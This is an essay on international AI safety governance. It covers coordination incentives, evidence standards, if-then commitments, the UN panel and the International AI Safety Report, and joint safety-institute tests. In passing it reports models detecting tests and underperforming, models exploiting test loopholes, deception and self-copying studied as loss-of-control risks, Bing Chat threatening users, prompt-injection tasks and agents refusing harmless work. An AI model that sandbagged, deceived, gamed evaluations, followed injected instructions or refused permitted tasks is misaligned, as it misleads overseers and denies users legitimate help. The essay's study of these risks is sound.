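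Countries still need to trust each other when an agreement is backed by trade penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that linking an agreement on global public goods to trade can at best turn it into a coordination game, in which each country still has to expect the others to take part.

A pact among two or three host states would resemble the Great Lakes agreement more than the Kyoto Protocol. If one side sped up, the other could do the same, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can be enough to sustain restraint now. The threat works only if each side can detect cheating in time. The third premise is therefore plausible for a small group whose members can observe each other, but doubtful for a large group that depends on its members' combined effort, unless someone pays.

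### The price of agreeing, and two alternatives

The fourth premise is about what states gain from an agreement after accounting for its drawbacks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) lists three drawbacks of coordination: it limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, and can involve long negotiations among countries that want different things.

The loss of sovereignty is serious because AI may affect a country's wealth and military strength for decades. A government that accepts an international limit takes the choice away from its own voters, and stronger states may have written the limit to suit themselves. Blomquist and colleagues report that critics have made this complaint about climate agreements, describing them as a means of economic control.

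Most countries, though, have already partly lost the choice of how much AI risk to run. A state without frontier developers may have the legal right to decide this but no way to affect what a laboratory abroad does. By joining an agreement, it gives up some freedom at home and gains some influence over that laboratory. A state that hosts frontier developers gets a worse exchange because it gives up real control, and it will reasonably ask for something in return.

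One argument for letting governments experiment with different rules is that nobody knows much about which safety measures work. Countries would learn more by trying different rules than by all adopting the same one, and a mistake in a shared rule would affect every country that adopted it. For example, some governments already impose duties on developers based on how much computing power they use to train a model. Developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, so a threshold based on training may miss capable models it was meant to cover. A threshold set by treaty would be harder to correct than one set by a single government.

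This is a good reason not to fix methods too early. Blomquist and colleagues point out that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or local rules and became international later. But countries learn from each other's experiments only if they share the results, which is also a form of cooperation. The freedom to experiment is also easiest to defend when a failure would harm only the country that is experimenting. A country that tries lax rules on publishing dangerous model weights puts other countries at risk too.

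International agreement may also be too slow. The best models improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years even within one country. By the time many governments have agreed on a text, it may describe models that nobody uses any more, and countries may have put off their own rules while waiting for it.

How long negotiations take depends on who takes part and what they are asked to give up. Competing aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on safety information and standards. Bengio and colleagues suggest in the Singapore Consensus that AI rivals could do the same with risk evaluations and some methods of verification, which offer little competitive advantage. Cooperation also does not require a single world body. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines the history of other international regimes and finds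 both advantages and disadvantages in centralising. Delay is a strong objection to a universal treaty with detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one to an exchange of test results among a few governments.

Some critics would leave these risks to the states where the developers are based. According to the International AI Safety Report, American developers produced 64.5 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and Chinese developers 24.2 per cent. If these two governments regulated their own companies well, most of the danger from new frontier models would be under control, without negotiations with the many countries that have no such companies. It would also be clear who was responsible for a failure. Blomquist and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea of AI safety as a global public good, worry that calling it everyone's responsibility could let the leading developers and states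 avoid accountability.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic rules alone. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably need several countries. Harm crosses borders. And competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. The first reason assumes there is an agreement to check, and the second doesn't explain why good rules in the host states wouldn't be enough. The third does answer critics who would leave regulation to the host states. When two host states are rivals, each government's willingness to regulate depends on what it expects of the other, so they would still need an agreement with each other.

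Host states also stop adding measures too early from the other states' point of view. Suppose the host that gained 4 from its first measure could take a second that also costs 3 but saves it only 2, while saving each of the other nine states 1. It would refuse, although the ten states together would gain 8 (2 + 9 − 3). The other states therefore have a reason to be involved, but mainly to pay for the extra measure or press the host to take it. They don't all need a say in how the hosts test their models.

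The other alternative is for each country to spend on resilience, such as vaccines, secure networks and manual back-ups. This protects the country that pays for it whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all, and it works even if other governments lie. Barrett expects that states will tend to spend less on preventing bioterrorism and more on limiting the damage, because each country receives only a small part of the worldwide benefit of preventing an attack and can't rely on others to prevent one.

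For a single small state this may well be the right decision, but it can be an expensive way for many states to protect themselves. Before smallpox was eradicated, the rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but kept vaccinating in case it returned. Ending vaccination saved them about $350 million a year, by the estimates Barrett cites, while the total international contribution to eradication was a one-time sum of about $100 million. Even so, voluntary contributions were small and the campaign nearly failed.

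The risk from AI cannot be eliminated permanently, because someone can always train a dangerous model again. Joint prevention would therefore be a permanent expense, as vaccination was, and countries would also need resilience for the times when prevention failed.

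## What evidence-based policy means when evidence is incomplete

Governments don't know how large most cross-border AI risks are, which makes it harder for them to keep paying for joint prevention. Many politicians and researchers respond by calling for "evidence-based" AI policy, though they don't all mean the same thing by it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines evidence-based policy as policy that relies on the best evidence available from scientific research and other systematic inquiry. Medicine often insists on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. Because the science of testing AI is young, the report accepts a wider range of evidence, including comparisons with past technologies, simulations, and tests in which people deliberately try to make a model fail. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon,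 which people can predict would do great damage without watching one explode.

Precautionary policy allows a government to act before it has proof. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain the principle that when harm could be irreversible, a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone preventive measures. But they add that a society would exhaust its resources if it guarded against every risk it could imagine, so someone still has to judge which risks are plausible.

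The first aim of evidence-seeking policy is to produce the missing information. A government might require developers to test their models, keep records and report accidents before it decides on limits.

Suppose a quick test suggests that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A government with a strict standard of proof would wait for a better study, a precautionary one would hold back the release, and an evidence-seeking one would order the study. A government can also hold back the release and order the study.

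### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to harm.

The dilemma arises partly because research lags behind the models. Uuk and colleagues published their review of the evidence on loss of control in October 2026, but the studies they graded covered models available up to mid-2025. A government that reads the review today learns mostly about systems that developers have since replaced.

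Tests are also poor predictors of how models behave in real use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models' rates of errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed below their ability. Developers know the most about how their models behave but keep much of that knowledge to themselves.

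How a government should respond depends on how long the evidence will take to arrive and whether it can reverse what it does now. Suppose an AI accident would cost a country $10 billion, and a safeguard that prevents it costs $100 million a year. The government thinks the yearly chance of the accident is either 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. Its expected loss without the safeguard is $155 million a year, the average of $10 million and $300 million, so it should buy the safeguard even though it is far from sure that the danger is serious.

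If a $5 million study could settle the question immediately, the expected cost would fall to $60 million, because half the time the government could do without the safeguard. If the study took six months and the government stayed unprotected until then, the expected cost for the year would be $110 million, more than the price of the safeguard. It would be better to run the safeguard during the study and drop it if the danger proved small, at an expected cost of $82.5 million. That works only if the government can drop it, so early measures should come with a review date.

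### How much proof to require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues in response that too high a standard of proof makes it harder to collect the evidence needed to meet it.

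Some researchers argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the fault but never published an account of its causes. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, such as openly prejudiced answers, and may miss subtler bias. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the Challenger disaster of 1986, when nine successful launches helped engineers discount the warnings. Much AI research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, and in earlier disputes tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more proof to delay action.

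The evidence can also be skewed towards alarm. Uuk and colleagues note that striking demonstrations of dangerous behaviour attract more attention than studies that find nothing. The history of tobacco companies shows that companies can use demands for proof as a tactic, but not every such demand is dishonest. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the same history but say they don't attribute the same motives to AI companies.

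The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

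They list 15 objectives, all of which a government could pursue without first deciding which risks are real:

- **Institutions:** a public body that studies AI risks and evaluates systems.
- **Documentation:** registration of frontier models, basic facts about each model, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, and records of security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures.
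- **Accountability:** access to these documents for regulators and, in redacted form, the public, and power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- **Other measures:** labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and reports of serious incidents.

By one count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these objectives, while the United States and Britain each met only one, by setting up a safety institute.

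Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that looks for a fault and records it may therefore be worse off than one that never looked. Requiring every developer to document dangers removes much of the advantage of not looking.

Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the risks to society. This argument is convincing for registration, but less so for independent assessments, which can delay a release and give outsiders access to trade secrets. They reply that leading developers have already promised many of these steps. They also address the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules, answering that it would do so only by persuading policymakers.

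Bommasani and colleagues similarly want policies that generate evidence as well as use it: more disclosure of how companies obtain data and test models, legal protection for outside researchers who test in good faith, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also want governments to revise the thresholds at which duties apply, and to replace the measure a threshold is based on if it stops tracking the danger.

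The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules. Casper and colleagues criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 others, for asking that risks meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. If a harm would be sudden and irreversible, that evidence might not arrive until the harm occurs. But a ban based on a mistaken prediction also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a new drug, and they are harder to identify.

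Bommasani and colleagues also advise governments to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what earlier technologies, such as search engines, already made possible. This stops governments from blaming AI for old problems, but the estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies compare a new model with existing models. If ten successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, none would look alarming compared with the one before, but together they would add 20 points.

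### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how directly each bears on harm in the real world.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | That a harm has happened, and often how | Harms that nobody has noticed or that haven't happened yet |
| Controlled experiments | Whether access to a model changes what people can do | Whether the same holds outside the laboratory or for a newer model |
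| Model evaluations | What a model did on a given set of tasks | That it can't do more, or that a real user would succeed with it |
| Forecasts | How likely a defined event seems to people who predict such things | Whether they are right about events without precedent |
| Expert judgement | Which dangers specialists take seriously, and why | A reliable probability |

This ranking is a poor guide to which risks deserve attention. Incidents are the strongest evidence, but a government that accepted only incidents would regulate fraud and would not act on engineered pandemics until one occurred. Drawing on the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that evidence of harm from scams, bias and privacy violations was established, while evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was growing but unclear. In the second edition,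 from February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations. Better evidence on hacking took about a year to arrive, and it came from attacks that had already happened.

Controlled experiments could in principle settle whether a model helps people make weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an ideal version, in which novices try to make and release a biological or chemical weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers might have people work with a harmless substitute, or give them a human expert to consult in place of a future model. Such trials are slow and expensive, so most testers use quizzes about biology or chemistry instead.

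Quick tests of biology knowledge are informative mainly when a model fails them, since a model that can't answer textbook questions is unlikely to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported in February that its models passed most of these tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

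The evidence on loss of control is weaker still. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six properties, including deception, "weakly plausible". The two studies of self-copying pointed in opposite directions. The balance of evidence was slightly negative for situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

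"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. For the most dangerous abilities, that may be unavoidable, since a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape could let it escape. Uuk and colleagues conclude that governments should keep investing in evaluation, without taking resources from risks that have stronger evidence. A regulator that demanded equally good evidence for every risk would consistently neglect risks that are dangerous to test.

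### The Delphi study of 272 experts

When there is little evidence from incidents and experiments, governments often ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to do this systematically for AI. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior expert.

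The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each had at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial publications. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 risks. They divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

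Without new measures, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With them, it stayed above 10 per cent for five, and above 5 per cent for all 24. Four of the risks that the experts rated most severe were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or cyber-offence | 21.5% | 12% |
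| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In these figures, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The value that Jones places on avoiding a small risk of death implies about $10 million a life, so a million deaths would count as $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a pandemic.

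The participants are also not a neutral sample. Some nominated themselves, and 20 per cent of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to reply, and each rated the dangers in their own specialism. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a survey estimate of 20 per cent would count as consistent with a forecast of 2 per cent.

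The order of the risks is also uncertain. Average severity ratings for the top five ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the margins of error for their chances of catastrophe overlap. The comparison between the two scenarios is imprecise too, because the researchers didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The experts didn't assess which measures would work.

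Even so, the study can help a government decide what to investigate first. If the 21.5 per cent figure were ten times too high, a 2.15 per cent chance of a $100 billion loss would still mean an expected loss of more than $2 billion. That would justify a good deal of testing, but it would be much weaker support for a ban.

### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment, also called an if-then commitment, states in advance which finding will trigger which measure. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they aren't ready. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can both agree to this, since the second group thinks it will require little more than testing. Transformer, a publication on AI, noted that the 2024 article by Bommasani and others had called for something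 very similar, a "blueprint" matching possible conditions to policy responses. Such a commitment would fill a gap in the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories never said what finding would oblige them to act.

Suppose two governments agree on a test in which 50 novices use a model to attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. If five or more succeed, the developer must secure the model's weights against theft and block dangerous requests before release. Suppose also that real attackers, who have time to find the best prompts and tools, would succeed 15 per cent of the time.

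Even if the testers use the model as skilfully as the attackers would, they will get fewer than five successes about 11 per cent of the time by chance. If they use it so badly that only 5 per cent of the novices succeed, they will miss the threshold about 90 per cent of the time. Both governments would then have kept their promise, but the model would be released without the extra safeguards, and officials would have a test result indicating that this was safe. If the developer had published the weights, nobody could correct the mistake.

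The Carnegie Endowment suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply when a model comes near the dangerous level. If two successes were enough to trigger them, the badly run test would miss the danger only 28 per cent of the time. But a fairly harmless model, with which 2 per cent of novices succeed, would trigger the safeguards 26 per cent of the time, up from 0.3 per cent. The right size for the buffer therefore depends on how much the safeguards cost and how bad a miss would be. A buffer is also little help against a model that detects the test and underperforms in response, because its score may be close to zero.

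Anthropic adopted the first policy making such commitments in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed with similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic reports that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025 without a definitive finding that its models had crossed the threshold. The commitment worked only because the company chose caution when the test was unclear. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

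In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and replaced some firm commitments with public goals that don't bind it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company no longer promised to withhold a potentially unsafe model if a competitor had released one first. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to promises a company wouldn't keep, but feared other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

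Anthropic's further reason was that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. An agreement between governments could bind competing developers at the same time, which no company can do alone. The governments would have to agree beforehand on which test counts, how large the buffer is, and who decides when the result is unclear.

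## How governments build shared evidence

Before two governments can agree on what a test result obliges them to do, they need evidence they both trust. They can ask experts to assess existing studies, as they do through the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel, or have their safety institutes run new tests on the models.

An assessment covers far more than any single test, but it depends on studies that other people chose to do and publish. Many of those people work for the companies that make the models. A new test can fill a gap in the research, but it covers only a few models and tasks, and the institutes have to run it the same way before they can compare results.

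### Two scientific assessments

The descriptions by Bengio and colleagues and the United Nations' *FAQ* suggest that the two assessment bodies work in similar ways.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at Bletchley asked for an evidence base on advanced AI | The General Assembly asked for yearly assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
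| Authors | More than 30 writers, with Yoshua Bengio as chair | 40 members, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| Selection | Britain asked Bengio to chair; governments and international bodies nominated advisers | The UN secretary-general proposed 40 of more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Governments' say over the text | Their nominees comment on a draft, but the writers decide | The UN doesn't review or approve the findings |
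| Subject | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of all non-military AI |
| Limits | No policy recommendations | No policy recommendations, no rules and no military AI |

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can both publish findings without a government's permission. Bengio and colleagues sent drafts of the report to companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and accepted comments where they thought it appropriate. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the report's secretariat. The UN panel's members serve as individuals and have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, though a scientist who depends on a government for a job may hesitate to contradict it.

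China is listed among the countries that nominated advisers for the February 2026 report, but the United States is not. The report still had American expertise, since many of its writers work at American universities. But the US government, which has the most frontier developers under its jurisdiction, had no nominee, and this may make it easier for it to ignore the report. The UN panel's members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian.

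The two groups reached similar conclusions about the risks. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that several companies had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons. Testing before release had also become less reliable, partly because more models exploited loopholes in the tests. Most measures for managing the risks were still voluntary.

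The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also found that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them, and that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess independently. It concluded that even the developers of closed models, who are best placed to prevent misuse, don't yet prevent it well enough.

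The panel also covered many other topics, including jobs, farming, children's rights and the thousands of languages that AI developers neglect. Bengio and colleagues had dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from their second edition, partly so that it would complement the panel's work.

Ressa said at a United Nations briefing on 1 July that the members had written their report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. She called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most disputed findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Findings that 40 scientists from 37 countries can accept are useful for persuading a sceptical government, but they are a poorer guide to rare catastrophes, where a minority of experts may have good reasons to expect something worse.

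The panel can also publish between its annual reports. On 21 September 2026, less than twelve weeks after the preliminary report, it released a thematic brief on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control (WAM, 2026). On the same day, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed both and urged governments to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

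The panel could not have made that proposal itself. When a reporter asked at the July briefing why it hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release, both co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not its job. That job belongs to governments, which meet to do it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Dialogue and gave it four themes: AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights. The Dialogue has at most two days a year to cover all four and no power to regulate, so it is better suited to hearing evidence than to deciding what action any finding should trigger.

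### Whether two bodies are better than one

Bengio leads or co-leads both efforts, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the February report. Both groups also draw on much of the same research, so governments shouldn't treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

The UN panel's main contribution is its standing. The General Assembly created it by consensus, so countries that were not invited to the Bletchley summit helped set it up, and every member state receives its findings at the same time. The International AI Safety Report depends on a summit mandate and the continued support of a few governments, whereas the panel is permanent and could continue if that support ended.

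The International AI Safety Report adds depth because it took months to write and covers only frontier risks, whereas the panel had weeks to cover all of AI. Having two bodies makes sense as long as they keep to this division of subjects, but the panel's September brief covered loss of control, one of the report's main topics. More such overlap would take up the time of a small group of specialists and let governments quote whichever of the two texts suited them.

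### The climate comparison

At the July briefing, a reporter from the news agency AFP compared the UN panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to assess climate research. The IPCC's scientists write long reports, but governments have much more control over the summary for policymakers. Government delegates approve its wording line by line, by consensus, while the scientists check that each change still fits the science.

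Government approval gives the summary a legitimacy that neither AI assessment has. A government that has accepted a sentence about sea levels can't easily dismiss it at the next climate negotiation. Because no government has approved any of the text in the AI assessments, a minister who dislikes a finding can treat it as the opinion of some scientists.

One drawback of requiring governments to agree on a report's wording is reduced accuracy, since a single determined government can hold out for weaker language. Bengio cited the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary as an example of how the truth suffers when people mix facts with preferences. People who had seen this happen had advised the panel to keep science and policy separate.

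The AFP reporter objected that describing the science hadn't worked for the climate, and asked whether the AI panel should at least warn governments where a given path would lead. The climate history supports this objection less than it seems to, because the IPCC, like the AI panel, doesn't prescribe policy. Governments approved its summaries for decades, which settled much of the argument about facts but didn't make anyone act, and emissions kept rising.

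The stronger reason not to copy the IPCC is that its process is too slow for AI. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, which is tolerable because the climate changes slowly and old measurements stay useful. Scientists can still study the ancient atmosphere using an ice core drilled in 1990. But developers replace AI models so quickly that researchers can learn little about the models people use now from a safety test of a 2024 model.

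Evidence about AI goes out of date faster than evidence about climate change. The planet warms by 0.02 to 0.03°C in a year. The UN panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months, or about 2.3 percentage points a month. If governments had spent a year approving the panel's text and progress had continued at that rate, the figure would have been about 28 points too low when published.

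Some findings about AI stay true for longer than benchmark scores do. For example, nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them, and developers know more about their models than regulators do. Governments could approve a short list of such findings and leave the fast-changing numbers to the scientists. That would give the assessment some of the IPCC's legitimacy without delaying all of it.

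### Joint tests since November 2024

The UN panel found a lack of measurements that don't come from the developers, and safety institutes can supply them. The institutes' international network held its first two joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, according to AISI, the British institute. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records that the network published the third in July 2025.

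Nine members took part in the second and third exercises: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States belongs to the network but is not on either list of participants.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards work in different languages. The third exercise covered AI agents and is described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). One part of that exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other dealt with hacking.

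| | Languages | Agents: fraud and leaks | Agents: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open-weight | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | Two unnamed open models |
| Languages | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119, with 10 attempts at each |
| What counted as success | A safe and relevant answer | Safe handling of the task | Solving a security puzzle |
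| Average success of each model | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% | 67.5% and 56.5% on the easier set, 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder |

In the language exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and included attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. They were weakest against the attempts to trick the model. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these prompts.

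English wasn't always the safest language, though. On privacy, one model's English answers were acceptable about 8 per cent less often than its answers in the best other language, and the other model's were acceptable 14 per cent less often. When a developer has tested a model in English, a government can't assume that the model will behave the same way, or worse, for citizens who use another language.

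The fraud and leak tests gave agents simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were openly criminal, and a safe agent would refuse them. Others were harmless requests, but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent should ignore. In a third group, the request was vague or risky, and the agent had to ask a question or leave out a password.

The low success rates include failures that did no harm. The evaluators also failed agents for refusing harmless tasks and, in some cases, for being unable to use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks, a score of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance.

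The institutes used both exercises mainly to study how to test models. They didn't aim to certify any model as safe, and they withheld which model got which score. Developers have long since surpassed those models, but what the institutes learned about their own methods remains useful.

### How far the method changed the scores

The choice of grader made a large difference. The institutes had AI models mark the answers and then had people check them. In the language exercise, the AI grader and the human disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the answers in Japanese, 15 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. They disagreed more in the tests of agents, on 15 to 36 per cent for one grader and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language.

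Vij and colleagues found that the most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, and the model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought the answer encouraged the test.

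An AI grader can distort comparisons between languages if it makes more errors in one than in another. Suppose a model answers safely 70 per cent of the time in both French and Telugu. If the grader misses a fifth of the unsafe answers in French, the measured score will be 76 per cent (70 + 0.2 × 30). If it misses two fifths in Telugu, the score will be 82 per cent, and the model will wrongly seem safer in Telugu.

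For the hacking tests, the British, EU and Australian institutes first ran the same baseline and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of tasks mattered most. Both models solved more than half of Intercode, a set of 79 tasks, but about a tenth or less of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks. Someone who saw only the Intercode results would think the models much more capable than someone who saw only the Cybench results.

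Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one model but not the other. As the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, the first model tried a much wider range of commands, but its average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent. The second model barely changed, probably because it had other settings that ruled out unlikely words. In the fraud and leak tests, South Korea's institute varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect. Institutes therefore can't assume that a setting with no effect in one test will have none in another.

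Most other changes had little effect on the hacking scores. New instructions made no significant difference, and agents scored hardly better with a limit of 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) than with 2.5 million. When the institutes removed one of the agents' programming tools, the agents usually found a way to work without it, but they used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, one model used 120 times as many additional tokens on Intercode.

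Faults in the tests were harder to spot. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" that was really named "encrypt.py", and Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Not all of these faults caused the failure, since a better agent might have worked around them. But an institute that looked only at the final score would have attributed all of these failures to the models' limits.

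### Making two institutes' results comparable

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Together with the joint exercises, it suggests the following procedure for two institutes that want to compare results:

1. They agree on what they want to know. A test of the most a model can do needs different settings from a test of how it usually behaves.
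2. They make sure they have the same model. Two hosting companies can offer a model under one name but run it with different text limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse.
3. They use the same version of the tasks, and record the temperature, the instructions, the tools and whether the model's safeguards were on.
4. If they adjust the settings to improve the score, they do so on separate tasks. The guide suggests 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks for adjustment and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, as a starting point.
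5. They mark the answers by the same criteria and with the same grader, and check a sample of an AI grader's marks against human ones.
6. They run each task several times and publish the margin of error.
7. They keep full logs. If the scores still differ, they can read what the model did and look for a bug, a refusal or cheating.

Identical settings are not always the fairest way to compare two models, because a prompt that suits one may confuse the other. An attacker would also look for whatever worked best. To learn how dangerous the models could be, an institute should therefore try to get the best performance out of each, even if that takes different prompts, but mark the results in the same way. The results then also depend on the testers' skill, so a lower score may only mean that one institute tried less hard. For this reason, the guide asks evaluators to record which settings they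 tried and rejected.

Following every step takes staff and computing time that smaller institutes may lack. The network's members did not settle what these institutes should do first. According to AISI, France's institute has since suggested that they start from the decision the test will inform, run a quick version of the test, and investigate further only if they find something.

The guide is also limited to automated tests that use existing sets of questions. It does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or trials of whether a model helps people do harm. For hacking and biological weapons, those are the tests governments need most. The members plan to work on agents next.

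Tests for the worst dangers are the hardest for outsiders to repeat. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods as openly as they can, but withhold sensitive material such as questions about chemical or biological weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. Publishing that material could help an attacker, and a developer might train its next model on the questions, deliberately or not. Two institutes that trust each other can exchange the questions in confidence and check each other's results, but a government outside that arrangement has to accept the results without checking them.

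## What companies and governments need from each other

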